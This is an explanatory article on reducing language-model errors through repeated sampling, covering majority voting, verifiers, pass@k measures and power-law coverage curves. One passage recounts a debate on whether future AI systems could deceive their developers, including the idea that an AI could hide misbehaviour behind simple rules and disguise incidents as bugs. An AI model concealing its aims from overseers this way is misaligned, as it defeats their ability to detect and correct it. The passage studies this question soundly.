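# Reducing the error probability of language models through repeated inference

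## What error amplification promises and assumes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes what text is likely to follow. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and sell them in products such as ChatGPT, which people use to answer questions, write programs and carry out longer tasks. The models get much of this right, but they also make mistakes, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones.

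Amplification, an old technique in computer science, runs an unreliable procedure repeatedly on the same input and combines the results, which makes the error much smaller than that of a single run. If an algorithm errs one time in three, a vote over about 250 runs errs at most one time in a million, and about 40 more runs reduce the error by another factor of ten. The algorithm itself doesn't have to improve. Whether repeated runs reduce a language model's errors in the same way depends on conditions that randomized algorithms meet by design and language models may not meet.

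### An answer as a random draw

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate program, the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the answer is complete. Each pick affects the probabilities of later tokens, so asking the same question twice can produce different reasoning and different final answers.

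A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model samples each token. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so a second run repeats the first, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. Amplification needs randomness so that repeated runs can produce different answers to count.

When the model and its settings are fixed, each question x has its own probability distribution over final answers. The per-question success probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer to x is right. The error probability δ(x) is the chance that a system's final answer to x is wrong. If the system samples one answer and returns it, δ(x) = 1 − p(x). Because p(x) cannot be read directly from the network, one estimates it by asking the model the same question many times and finding the fraction of answers that are right.

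Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The score is usually an average error rate, the mean of δ(x) over all the questions, so it doesn't show how δ(x) varies between questions. An average of 10% could come from a model that errs one time in ten on every question, or from one that is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Repeated runs would remove nearly all of the first model's errors but none of the second's.

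Errors can be random or systematic. A fresh sample on the same input would probably not repeat a random error. When the error is systematic, the model's most likely answer to the input is wrong, and more samples only confirm it. Real models make both kinds of error, on questions that vary widely in difficulty.

### What a vote achieves

Complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources needed to solve them, calls the class of problems where voting is sure to work BPP, short for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm with access to coin flips can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. This probability comes only from the coin flips, not from a random choice of input, so an algorithm that does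 well on typical inputs but exceeds the error bound on a few does not qualify. The 1/3 is a convention, since any positive constant below 1/2 gives the same class.

Suppose we run such an algorithm k times on one input, with fresh coin flips each time, and take the majority answer. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th run is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let S = X₁ + … + X_k. Each run is right with probability at least 2/3, so the expected value of S is at least 2k/3. If we count a tie as a failure, the majority vote fails only when S is at most k/2, which is at least 2k/3 − k/2 = k/6 below its expected value.

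Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that large shortfalls of this kind are very rare. For k independent variables that each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their sum falls t or more below its expected value is at most exp(−2t²/k). Putting t = k/6 makes the exponent 2(k/6)²/k = k/18, and so

Pr[the majority is wrong] ≤ exp(−k/18).

To bring the error down to one in a million, k must be at least 18 × ln(1,000,000), which is 18 × 13.8, or 249 runs. Each further tenfold reduction takes 18 × ln 10, or about 41 more runs, however small the error already is. The bound is reasonably tight for this purpose, since the sharper Chernoff bound only lowers 249 to 235. The bound is of little use when k is small. At p = 2/3, an exact calculation gives an error of 7/27, or 26%, for three runs and 21% for five, compared with 33% for a single run.

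The same derivation for a general p above 1/2 gives exp(−2k(p − ½)²), so the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, p − ½. Reducing the error to one in a million takes 44 runs at p = 0.9, 691 at p = 0.6 and about 69,000 at p = 0.51. This is why theorists distinguish BPP from PP, a larger class that John Gill defined in 1977. PP requires only that the algorithm be right with probability above one half, so the margin may shrink exponentially as inputs get longer. A majority vote still converges on the right answer, but it can take too many runs to be practical.

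The formula is symmetrical, so a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more likely, even if that answer is wrong. If p is 1/3 on a yes-or-no question, exp(−k/18) is an upper bound on the probability that the majority is right. With the 249 runs that would make a good algorithm nearly infallible, the model's majority answer to this question would almost always be wrong.

### When something can recognise a right answer

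Voting is the method for someone who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Often there is a better tool, a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer: a test that runs a program, say, or software that checks each step of a formal proof. Imagine for the moment a perfect one, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. A single right answer among the k samples is now enough, and the system fails only if all k samples are wrong, which happens with probability

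(1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.1, a majority vote between two answers would not work. With a perfect verifier, 132 draws bring the error probability below one in a million, since 0.9 to the power 132 is about 0.0000009. Few questions will need that many, because the system stops at the first acceptance, which comes after ten draws on average. When p is small, the number of draws required for a given δ is close to ln(1/δ)/p, and at p = 0.01 the same target takes up to 1,375 draws. The method works for any p above zero, not only above one half, if the budget is large enough.

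The failures are also less harmful. After 132 rejections the system can report that it has no answer, whereas a vote that goes wrong returns a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. A counterpart in complexity theory is ZPP, the class of problems for which a fast randomized algorithm returns either the correct answer or "do not know", with "do not know" at most half the time on any input.

One-sided error lies between these two cases, since one of the two possible answers is always right and the other may be wrong. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, for example, picks a random number, called the base, and does a short calculation with it. If the number under test is composite, the calculation shows this for at least three quarters of the possible bases, and it never identifies a prime as composite. A composite number therefore passes ten rounds with probability at most (1/4)¹⁰,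 just under one in a million. This bound holds even for a composite number chosen to fool the test, because whoever chose it does not control the random bases.

There is no such theorem for language models. Verifiers in practice also accept some wrong answers, so the error no longer goes to zero as k grows.

### The conditions on a model

Together, the two formulas depend on four conditions, including those for the vote. One can prove that these conditions hold for a randomized algorithm, but for a language model they are empirical claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

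The vote needs a single run to succeed with probability above one half on every input, by a margin that does not vanish. When a question has many possible answers, a weaker condition is enough. A plurality vote, which takes the most frequent answer, will be right given enough runs if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. But this condition must still hold on every input, and no one has proved that it does for a model on any interesting set of questions. If it fails on some inputs, the average error falls as k grows and then levels off, and repeating the whole vote on the questions it still gets wrong produces the same wrong answers.

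Independence is easier to get than people tend to assume. If every run starts from the same prompt and the sampler uses fresh random numbers, the answers to a given question are independent draws from the model's distribution for that question, even though they all come from one network. The problem that people often attribute to correlated errors is that the shared network makes p(x) low on certain questions, which violates the condition on success rather than independence.

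Real dependence arises when all the runs share something that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose a system does one web search and gives the results to every run. If the search returns a misleading page one time in twenty, and every run then answers wrongly, the vote will be wrong at least one time in twenty, however many runs there are. Runs are also dependent when their prompts include earlier runs' answers.

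If each run is right with probability p and every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of right votes among k runs is p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. As k grows, this approaches ρp(1 − p) instead of zero. With p = 2/3 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the vote share never drops below 0.149. The expected share is only 0.167 above one half, so a drop of little more than one standard deviation is enough to make the majority wrong, no matter how many runs vote. Repeating the entire procedure, including the search, can reveal this problem if the outcome changes more often than exp(−k/18) allows.

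Voting also requires a way to recognize when two answers are the same. This is easy for answers like "yes" or "42", but two correct proofs of a theorem or two good summaries of a document will almost never match word for word, so 250 samples may yield 250 candidates with one vote each. A program has to convert the answers to a standard form, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count together, or group them by meaning, and the grouping has its own error rate. A verifier avoids this problem because it evaluates each candidate separately.

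The last condition is that nobody adapts the input to the system. An algorithm in BPP succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every input, so it does not matter who chooses the input, as long as the choice comes before the coin flips. A model's success rate is known only for inputs from a particular source, such as a benchmark or last month's users. An attacker who can try one input after another will look for those on which p(x) is low. A defence therefore has to keep the error small simultaneously on all the inputs the attacker can reach, which theorists usually show with a union bound (adding up the error probabilities of all those inputs). A system with this weakness can do well on every test set and still fail repeatedly for one persistent user.

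### Barak's challenge

Even where repetition helps, it takes more compute, an issue raised pointedly in a June 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about the risks of AI write. Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) described several kinds of work that might avert a catastrophe from AI systems with aims their makers did not intend. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied in the comments, and the two debated how reliable such systems would become.

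Barak first argued that if developers could not make an AI system perfect at the task they had built it for, there was no reason to expect it to be close to perfect at deceiving them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could do amazing things but still made mistakes when multiplying two moderately large numbers. Getting an AI system from 95% to 99% to 99.9% took huge efforts, which he thought was part of the reason self-driving cars were not yet in use. Karnofsky agreed about the systems of the day but expected future ones to differ. He argued that companies would work on reliability because customers want it, that larger models and better data had already improved it, and that a model that almost never makes mistakes in its work might almost never make them when it deceives.

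Barak answered by contrasting algorithms with networks. If a randomized algorithm is right at least two times in three, running it k times and taking the majority answer reduces the error probability exponentially in k. He estimated the error at about exp(−k/10), "or something like that". Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of exp(−k/18), but the argument doesn't depend on the constant. The same calculation applies to a noisy channel that flips one bit in three, if the sender repeats each bit and the receiver takes the majority. In many such settings, reaching an error probability of δ requires resources proportional to log(1/δ). Barak gave this as the reason why several fields of engineering can reach "five nines", a success rate of 99.999%.

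In 2023, he saw neural networks as following a different curve. Scaling laws are empirical fits of a network's error to the computation that goes into it. In those fits, he wrote, k times the computation cut the error only to something like k^(−α), with α smaller than one. Reaching an error of δ therefore takes about (1/δ)^(1/α) times the computation, a negative power of δ.

If α = 1/2, error falls as k^(−1/2). Reducing the error rate from one in ten to one in a million, a factor of 100,000, then requires 100,000 squared, or 10 billion, times the computation. The table compares this with the two formulas for repeated runs.

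| Error probability wanted | Votes needed at p = 2/3 | Draws needed with a perfect verifier at p = 0.1 | Multiple of compute needed if error falls as k^(−1/2), starting from 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 44 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 | 88 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 249 | 132 | 10,000,000,000 |

From one row to the next, the computation needed for repetition increases by a fixed amount, while the computation needed under the power law increases by a factor of 10,000. Even with α = 1, a higher exponent than Barak would grant, the last row would take 100,000 times the computation.

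The comparison is slightly inexact because the scaling laws of the time were mainly about training, the one-off process that sets the network's numbers, whereas votes and repeated draws use inference compute, the computation used when the finished model answers. Later in the thread, Barak extended his claim to inference. He knew of no way to reach a failure probability of δ with only O(log(1/δ)) extra inference compute, and thought the amount needed was still a negative power of δ. He pointed out that ChatGPT used the same effort on a request for a joke as on a request for medical advice, and he expected that to change. Developers now offer models whose reasoning effort the user can adjust. This makes it possible to measure how the compute needed grows as the failure probability falls, and the relationship could still turn out to be a power law.

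A scaling law also describes average error over many inputs, whereas exp(−k/18) bounds the error on one input. Both can hold for the same system, because the average over easy and hard questions can fall slowly even while the error on each question falls exponentially. So the slow curves of 2023 do not by themselves show that amplification fails on individual questions. They do fit Barak's practical point that a buyer who wants 99.9% accuracy on all kinds of questions may have to pay an enormous amount for it.

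Karnofsky made a different objection, based on how people achieve reliability. Individuals are rather unreliable, but they can become highly reliable through what he called scaffolding. They put in more effort when the stakes are high, consult one another, catch what a colleague missed, and set up procedures. AI systems might do the same once they can judge how far to trust their own conclusions and can use extra effort well, for instance by approaching a question from several angles. The system as a whole could then hardly ever fail, even if baseline reliability stayed low. Barak had earlier given his own example, observing that code reviews and unit tests exist to keep a large program reliable and do little to get it written quickly.

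He accepted that variable effort was the likely path but doubted that the effort would be small. He added that effort spent on deception might be visible from outside and could take away from the system's assigned task; a 99.9% chance of not getting caught would take "a very noticeable effort". Karnofsky was not convinced that the effort had to be large. He argued that people work every day beside colleagues they would fire if they could, and hide it by following simple rules such as being nice unless the situation is very unusual. They also don't need to be perfect, because many odd incidents are ambiguous, and those of an AI system might pass for bugs.

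Neither of them offered a measurement, and the argument about procedures leaves open how much more computation is needed as δ shrinks. A test would have to check whether reviewers miss the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer of a document misses one mistake in ten, independently of the others. Five reviewers together then miss one in 100,000, and each additional reviewer cuts the remainder tenfold. The number of reviewers needed therefore grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, the scaling that Barak said was missing. But suppose two mistakes in a hundred are ones that no reviewer would recognise, perhaps because the reviewers all learned the subject from the same textbook. Then about 2% of mistakes get through whether there are five reviewers or fifty.

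## Measuring how often the model fails on each question

Whether a vote or a verifier can correct a model's errors on a question depends on p, the probability that the model answers that question correctly, so the first step is to estimate p for each question. Benchmark scores usually come from one run per question, which cannot show whether another run would give the same result.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran a benchmark for agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs, only 12 passed every time. The average score barely changed between the original run and the repeats, because about as many tasks switched from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

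### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a question is right. Its average over a benchmark is the coverage. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs are right. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this stricter measure for work in which an agent has to succeed every time. If the runs are independent, then for a question with success probability p

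pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

At p = 0.6 and k = 5, pass@k is 99%, the success rate possible with a perfect verifier choosing among the five answers, and pass^k is 8%, the chance that all five unchecked answers are right.

If s of n runs give the right answer, substituting s/n for p underestimates pass@k on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. The standard estimator of pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k runs, chosen from the n, that contain at least one success, which is 1 − (n−s choose k)/(n choose k). For pass^k, it is the share that contain only successes, (s choose k)/(n choose k). Both estimators are right on average, but neither works for k larger than n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor bounds what further training could achieve.

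An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single evaluation, so estimating pass^k well takes many more than k runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, estimates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. This follows from the formula, since only one of the 45 ways of choosing eight runs out of ten consists entirely of successes. But an agent with p = 0.8 has a true pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or 17%. Ten runs of such an agent would give an estimate of 0 if it succeeded at most seven times, 2% if it succeeded eight times, 20% for nine and 100% for ten.

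Raising a benchmark's average score to the k-th power also does not give its pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all of eight runs. If the success probability p had been 0.61 on every task, the model would have completed only 0.61⁸, or about 2%, in all eight. The excess must come from tasks that the model almost never failed.

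### Similar averages, opposite prospects

Current models differ widely in this respect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program then checked whether the right records, and no others, had changed. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, is the success rate on the tasks that the model did not complete all 20 times.

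| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs | Success per run on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 45.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a point of each other on a single run. Astra completed nearly half of the tasks without a failure, so it is the better choice for someone who can find out which tasks those are but can't check the results. On the remaining tasks, it succeeded in an average of only 21.5% of its runs. Given that average, it can have succeeded at least half the time on at most 43% of them, so most of its runs failed on at least 30% of the benchmark's tasks.

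Kimi-K3 fails at least once on most tasks but rarely fails every attempt. At least one of its 20 runs succeeded on 93.9% of the tasks, so a perfect verifier would raise its score by more than 36 points. A company could not get all of that gain in practice, because the test restores the database before every attempt, while a refund that an agent wrongly issues to a real customer is not reversed before the next attempt.

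Requiring success in every run can also reverse a ranking. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 difficult programming tasks, five times each. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and Astra on 36. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 on 9, though this difference is small. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another programming benchmark, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

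Neither measure shows how well a vote would work, since that depends on how many questions lie on each side of the threshold for a vote. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, which roughly shows this distribution. A histogram of the estimated p over all questions shows it in more detail.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

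In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) systematically studied how coverage grows with the number of samples, using models that are now old. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on tasks in mathematics, formal proof and programming. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

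On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects, the researchers made only 250 attempts per report because each attempt was expensive. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best published system at the time fixed 43% with one. A bug counted as fixed if the code passed the unit tests, but some of those tests were faulty.

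Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows log c ≈ a·k^b, with a and b negative. When coverage is close to one, −log c is approximately 1 − c, so the share of unsolved problems shrinks roughly as a power of k. The fit was good for most models and tasks but visibly poor for some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

The same Llama model's results on 128 MATH problems show how slowly a power law falls. Coverage was 82.9% after 100 samples and 98.44% after 10,000, so taking 100 times as many samples cut the unsolved share by a factor of 11, from 17.1% to 1.56%. This decline is roughly proportional to k^(−0.52), but the exponent is imprecise because 1.56% represents only two problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, the unsolved share after 10,000 samples would instead have been 0.171^100, or about 10^(−77).

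### How exponentials add up to a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that these results are puzzling, because the chance that all k samples fail on any one problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. They plotted each problem separately, using the earlier data for the Pythia models on MATH and a second data set of repeated attacks on chatbots. Every curve fell exponentially, while the average over the problems followed a power law.

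This happens because of how p, the chance of solving a question in one draw, varies across the benchmark. After k draws, the model has solved nearly all questions with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it, so the average failure rate is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k. Increasing k tenfold adds mainly the questions with p between 1/(10k) and 1/k, and how fast the average falls depends on how many questions have p below that range.

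To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of success probabilities over the questions. The average failure rate after k draws is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

When k is large, only small values of p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that f(p) behaves like c·p^(a−1) near zero, with c and a positive. Substituting z = kp, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) do in *More Bang for the Buck*, gives

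∫₀^∞ e^(−kp) c p^(a−1) dp = c k^(−a) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(a−1) dz = c Γ(a) k^(−a).

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(a), which is constant for fixed a, so the average falls as k^(−a). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then a = 1 and the exact average is 1/(k + 1). When a is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so there are many very hard questions and the average falls slowly.

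Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average can arise only if the density has this shape near zero. The exponent therefore measures the benchmark's hardest questions. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reaches a similar result in a linear model simple enough to solve on paper. Once that model has learned the average answer well, the tail of hard cases alone determines the exponent.

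*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if f(p) vanishes as fast as exp(−1/p) near zero, the average failure rate falls faster than any power of k. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the attack data, behaved this way because every prompt eventually succeeded, leaving no tail of very hard ones. The average failure rate on a finite benchmark also cannot follow a power law forever. If all the questions have p above zero, the hardest one eventually dominates the average, which then declines exponentially.

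### What this does to the polynomial cost

The derivation shows that the mix of questions alone can produce curves like the 2024 coverage curves, so those curves do not confirm Barak's negative power of δ, even though they appear to. On each question with p above zero, the number of checked draws needed still grows only as log(1/δ). Such a mix cannot occur in BPP, where p is by definition at least 2/3 on every input. There is then no density near zero, and the average failure probability also falls exponentially.

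The average failure rate over all questions falls as a power of the number of draws, so reaching a low average can take many draws. Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With that exponent, reducing the average failure rate tenfold takes 10^(1/0.34), or about 870, times as many draws per question.

Fewer attempts are needed if solved questions are not sampled again. In Meir and colleagues' scheme, each unsolved question gets one attempt per round and leaves the queue as soon as an attempt passes the check. The total number of attempts then grows as k^(1−a) instead of k, so the tenfold reduction takes about 87 times as many attempts in total. The number of attempts needed still follows a power law, but it is much smaller.

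The order in which a system attempts questions also matters. When a is below one, the expected number of draws until the first success on a randomly chosen question is infinite, so a system that finishes each question before starting the next will eventually get stuck. A small Llama model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems when it tried each one once, but only 34% when it used the same number of attempts and stayed on each problem until it solved it.

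It is unclear how far these exponents apply to other questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the tail is partly due to benchmark design, because test designers choose questions that are neither all easy nor all impossible. The exponent also depends on the model. Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b solved almost all of HumanEval within a few rounds, which left too few unsolved problems to estimate an exponent. The same models would presumably show a tail again on harder questions.

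### Questions that stay unsolved

If a share z of the questions has p = 0, the average failure rate levels off at z as the number of samples k grows. On a log-log plot of the failure rate against k, the straight line of the power law then flattens.

Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would, in principle, solve every question with unlimited samples. But a question with p = 10^(−12) is practically impossible to solve with any realistic number of samples, and many samplers discard very unlikely tokens. All eight Pythia models failed all the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues guessed that these models had seen too little code in training.

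A floor may also come from an error in the test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 school mathematics problems, and the reference answer to the remaining one turned out to be wrong. More sampling would not have helped, and a more accurate model would have failed just as consistently. The questions at the floor are therefore worth reading before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Fitting the hard end

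Suppose the model has answered a question wrong every time so far. If p = 0.01, the probability of n wrong answers in a row is 0.99^n, which is 37% for n = 100 and 5% for n = 299. About 300 wrong answers in a row are therefore enough to make p = 0.01 implausible. However, p could still be above zero. With p = 0.001, the model would give 300 wrong answers in a row 74% of the time, and excluding that value takes about 3,000 samples. In general, the number of samples needed grows as 1/p.

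In a large benchmark, even 299 samples per question will miss some questions that the model can answer. If the model has a success probability of p = 0.01 on each of 200 questions, it will fail all 299 times on about ten of them. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times, which leaves much more doubt, since a model with p = 0.05 on a task has a 36% chance of failing every run. Kimi-K3 could probably complete some of the roughly 30 tasks that it never completed in those runs.

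Deciding whether a vote would work requires a precise estimate of p when p is near 0.5. With 100 samples, the standard error there is five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.45 from 0.55 with confidence. With 1,000 samples, it falls to 1.6 points. In all these measurements, each run must start without a cache or modified database left over from an earlier attempt.

Taking the same number of samples on every question is a wasteful way to measure the tail, because coverage at k = 1,000 is almost the same whether an easy question has p = 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues therefore give each new sample to the question with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing the question with the fewest attempts (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025).

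They then assume that p follows a beta distribution over the questions, with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero, this density has the shape that produces a power law with exponent α. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The predicted average failure rate after k draws is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function.

The more common method estimates pass@k for small k, plots it on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line to large k. Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why this fails. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal variance, but the errors here are correlated, because all the points come from the same samples, and their variance differs from point to point. The data may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k too large for the sampling budget.

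Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. Up to k = 10, the first term is the larger one, and a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 on a log-log plot predicts a failure rate of 0.025% at k = 10,000. The true rate there is 0.8%, about thirty times higher, because the second term shrinks more slowly and is now the larger one.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on problems with 10,000 real samples each, from the same two data sets that Schaeffer's group used. The straight-line method sometimes predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the problems. The alternative that Schaeffer's group proposed sorts the estimated success rates into bins before fitting a distribution. It consistently underestimated coverage at large k because it put too much weight on the hardest questions. The beta fit with the adaptive choice of questions gave the closest predictions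 across models and data sets.

A beta distribution puts no questions at exactly p = 0, however, so the fitted curve always predicts that the model will eventually solve every question. The curve can miss a floor that lies below the failure rates in the data. With 10,000 samples per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000, so their tests don't show whether the curve holds beyond that point.

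## Voting over repeated answers

Voting is the simplest way to combine several answers, and it needs neither a verifier nor extra training. A program sends the same prompt to the model k times at a temperature above zero and extracts the final answer from each reply. It then converts the answers to a standard form so that equivalent ones match, and returns the most common one.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure for language models and named it self-consistency. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. They expected different correct chains to end in the same answer and mistaken ones to end in different answers, so that the right answer would get the most votes even if many chains were wrong. The vote counts only the final answers.

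PaLM-540B, then one of Google's largest models, scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it gave a single answer at temperature zero. Voting over 40 sampled answers per question raised its score to 74.4%. The smaller UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle about whether a coin lies heads up after several flips, UL2-20B scored 50.4% without the vote and 50.5% with it, about what guessing between the two answers would give.

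Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole reply, adjusted for length. The weighted vote scored 74.1%, no better than the unweighted vote. PaLM assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong replies, so the weights hardly changed the count.

### The limit of the vote

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that as the number of answers k grows, the vote on each question converges to the model's most likely answer. An answer's probability is its total over all chains of reasoning that end in it. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of questions on which the most likely answer is right. This limit is 100% only if the model has no systematic errors on the benchmark. The expected accuracy differs from the limit by at most a constant times c^(−k), for some c above 1.

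The exponential rate comes from a calculation on one question. Let Δ be the difference in probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Compare the leader with any one rival. Each sample changes the leader's margin over this rival by +1, −1 or 0, and by at least Δ on average. By Hoeffding's bound, the rival has drawn level or gone ahead after k samples with probability at most exp(−kΔ²/2). Adding this up over r possible rivals gives

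Pr[the vote does not return the most likely answer] ≤ r · exp(−kΔ²/2).

With two possible answers and p = 2/3, the lead Δ is 1/3, which again gives the bound exp(−k/18) for a BPP algorithm. The number of samples needed still grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the constant c in the theorem depends on the benchmark question with the smallest lead. This constant can be so close to 1 that the exponential rate is of little practical use.

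Over a large population of questions, near-ties can produce a power law, as very hard questions do for coverage. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that p has density 2p between 0 and 1. For odd k, the accuracy of the vote works out to exactly

3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)).

Majority-vote accuracy starts at 2/3 for a single answer and approaches 3/4 as the number of answers k grows, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. This convergence is slowed by questions whose probability p of a correct answer is near one half, rather than by the questions with p near zero that slow the growth of coverage.

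### When more votes lower accuracy

The limit can also be lower than the accuracy of a single answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability 0.85 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 40%.

| Votes | Accuracy where p = 0.85 | Accuracy where p = 0.4 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
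| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 69.7% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 60.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Five votes give the best result, 21 do no better than one, and 101 do much worse. The reason is that the vote settles the easier questions first. Adding two votes to an odd number 2j − 1 can change the result only if the count stands at j to j − 1 and both new votes go to the side that is behind. The resulting change in accuracy on a question is

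(2j−1 choose j) · [p(1 − p)]^j · (2p − 1).

At p = 0.85, p(1 − p) is 0.1275, so the gains soon become tiny. At p = 0.4, it is 0.24, so the losses continue for much longer. Weighted by the shares of the two groups, the gains exceed the losses for j = 1 and j = 2, but the losses are larger from j = 3 on.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall in real data. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice benchmarks. On 500 fact-checking claims with four possible verdicts each, accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. For one of these claims, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls was almost certain to be wrong.

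Their formula for the best number of calls gives 5.2 for the mixture in the table, which agrees with the calculation. But their theorem on the shape of the curve is printed with its conditions reversed, so it wrongly predicts that accuracy in this example keeps rising with more calls. In their simulation with success probabilities of 0.85 and 0.4, accuracy rises and then falls, as in the table. With probabilities of 0.65 and 0.1, it falls and then rises, because the vote settles on wrong answers to the hard questions before it settles on right answers to the easy ones.

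Finding the best k requires a sample of questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions the system will face. Without known answers, a decline like the one in the table can't be detected, because repeated votes also agree on wrong answers.

### Limits for newer models, and when to stop

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) used at least 80 answers per question to estimate the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of answers grows, for 11 openly available models. This limit was higher than the accuracy of a single answer for every model on every benchmark tested. The table shows the six models tested on both AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four options each.

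| Model | AIME 2025, one answer | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% | 80.0% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0% | 73.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |

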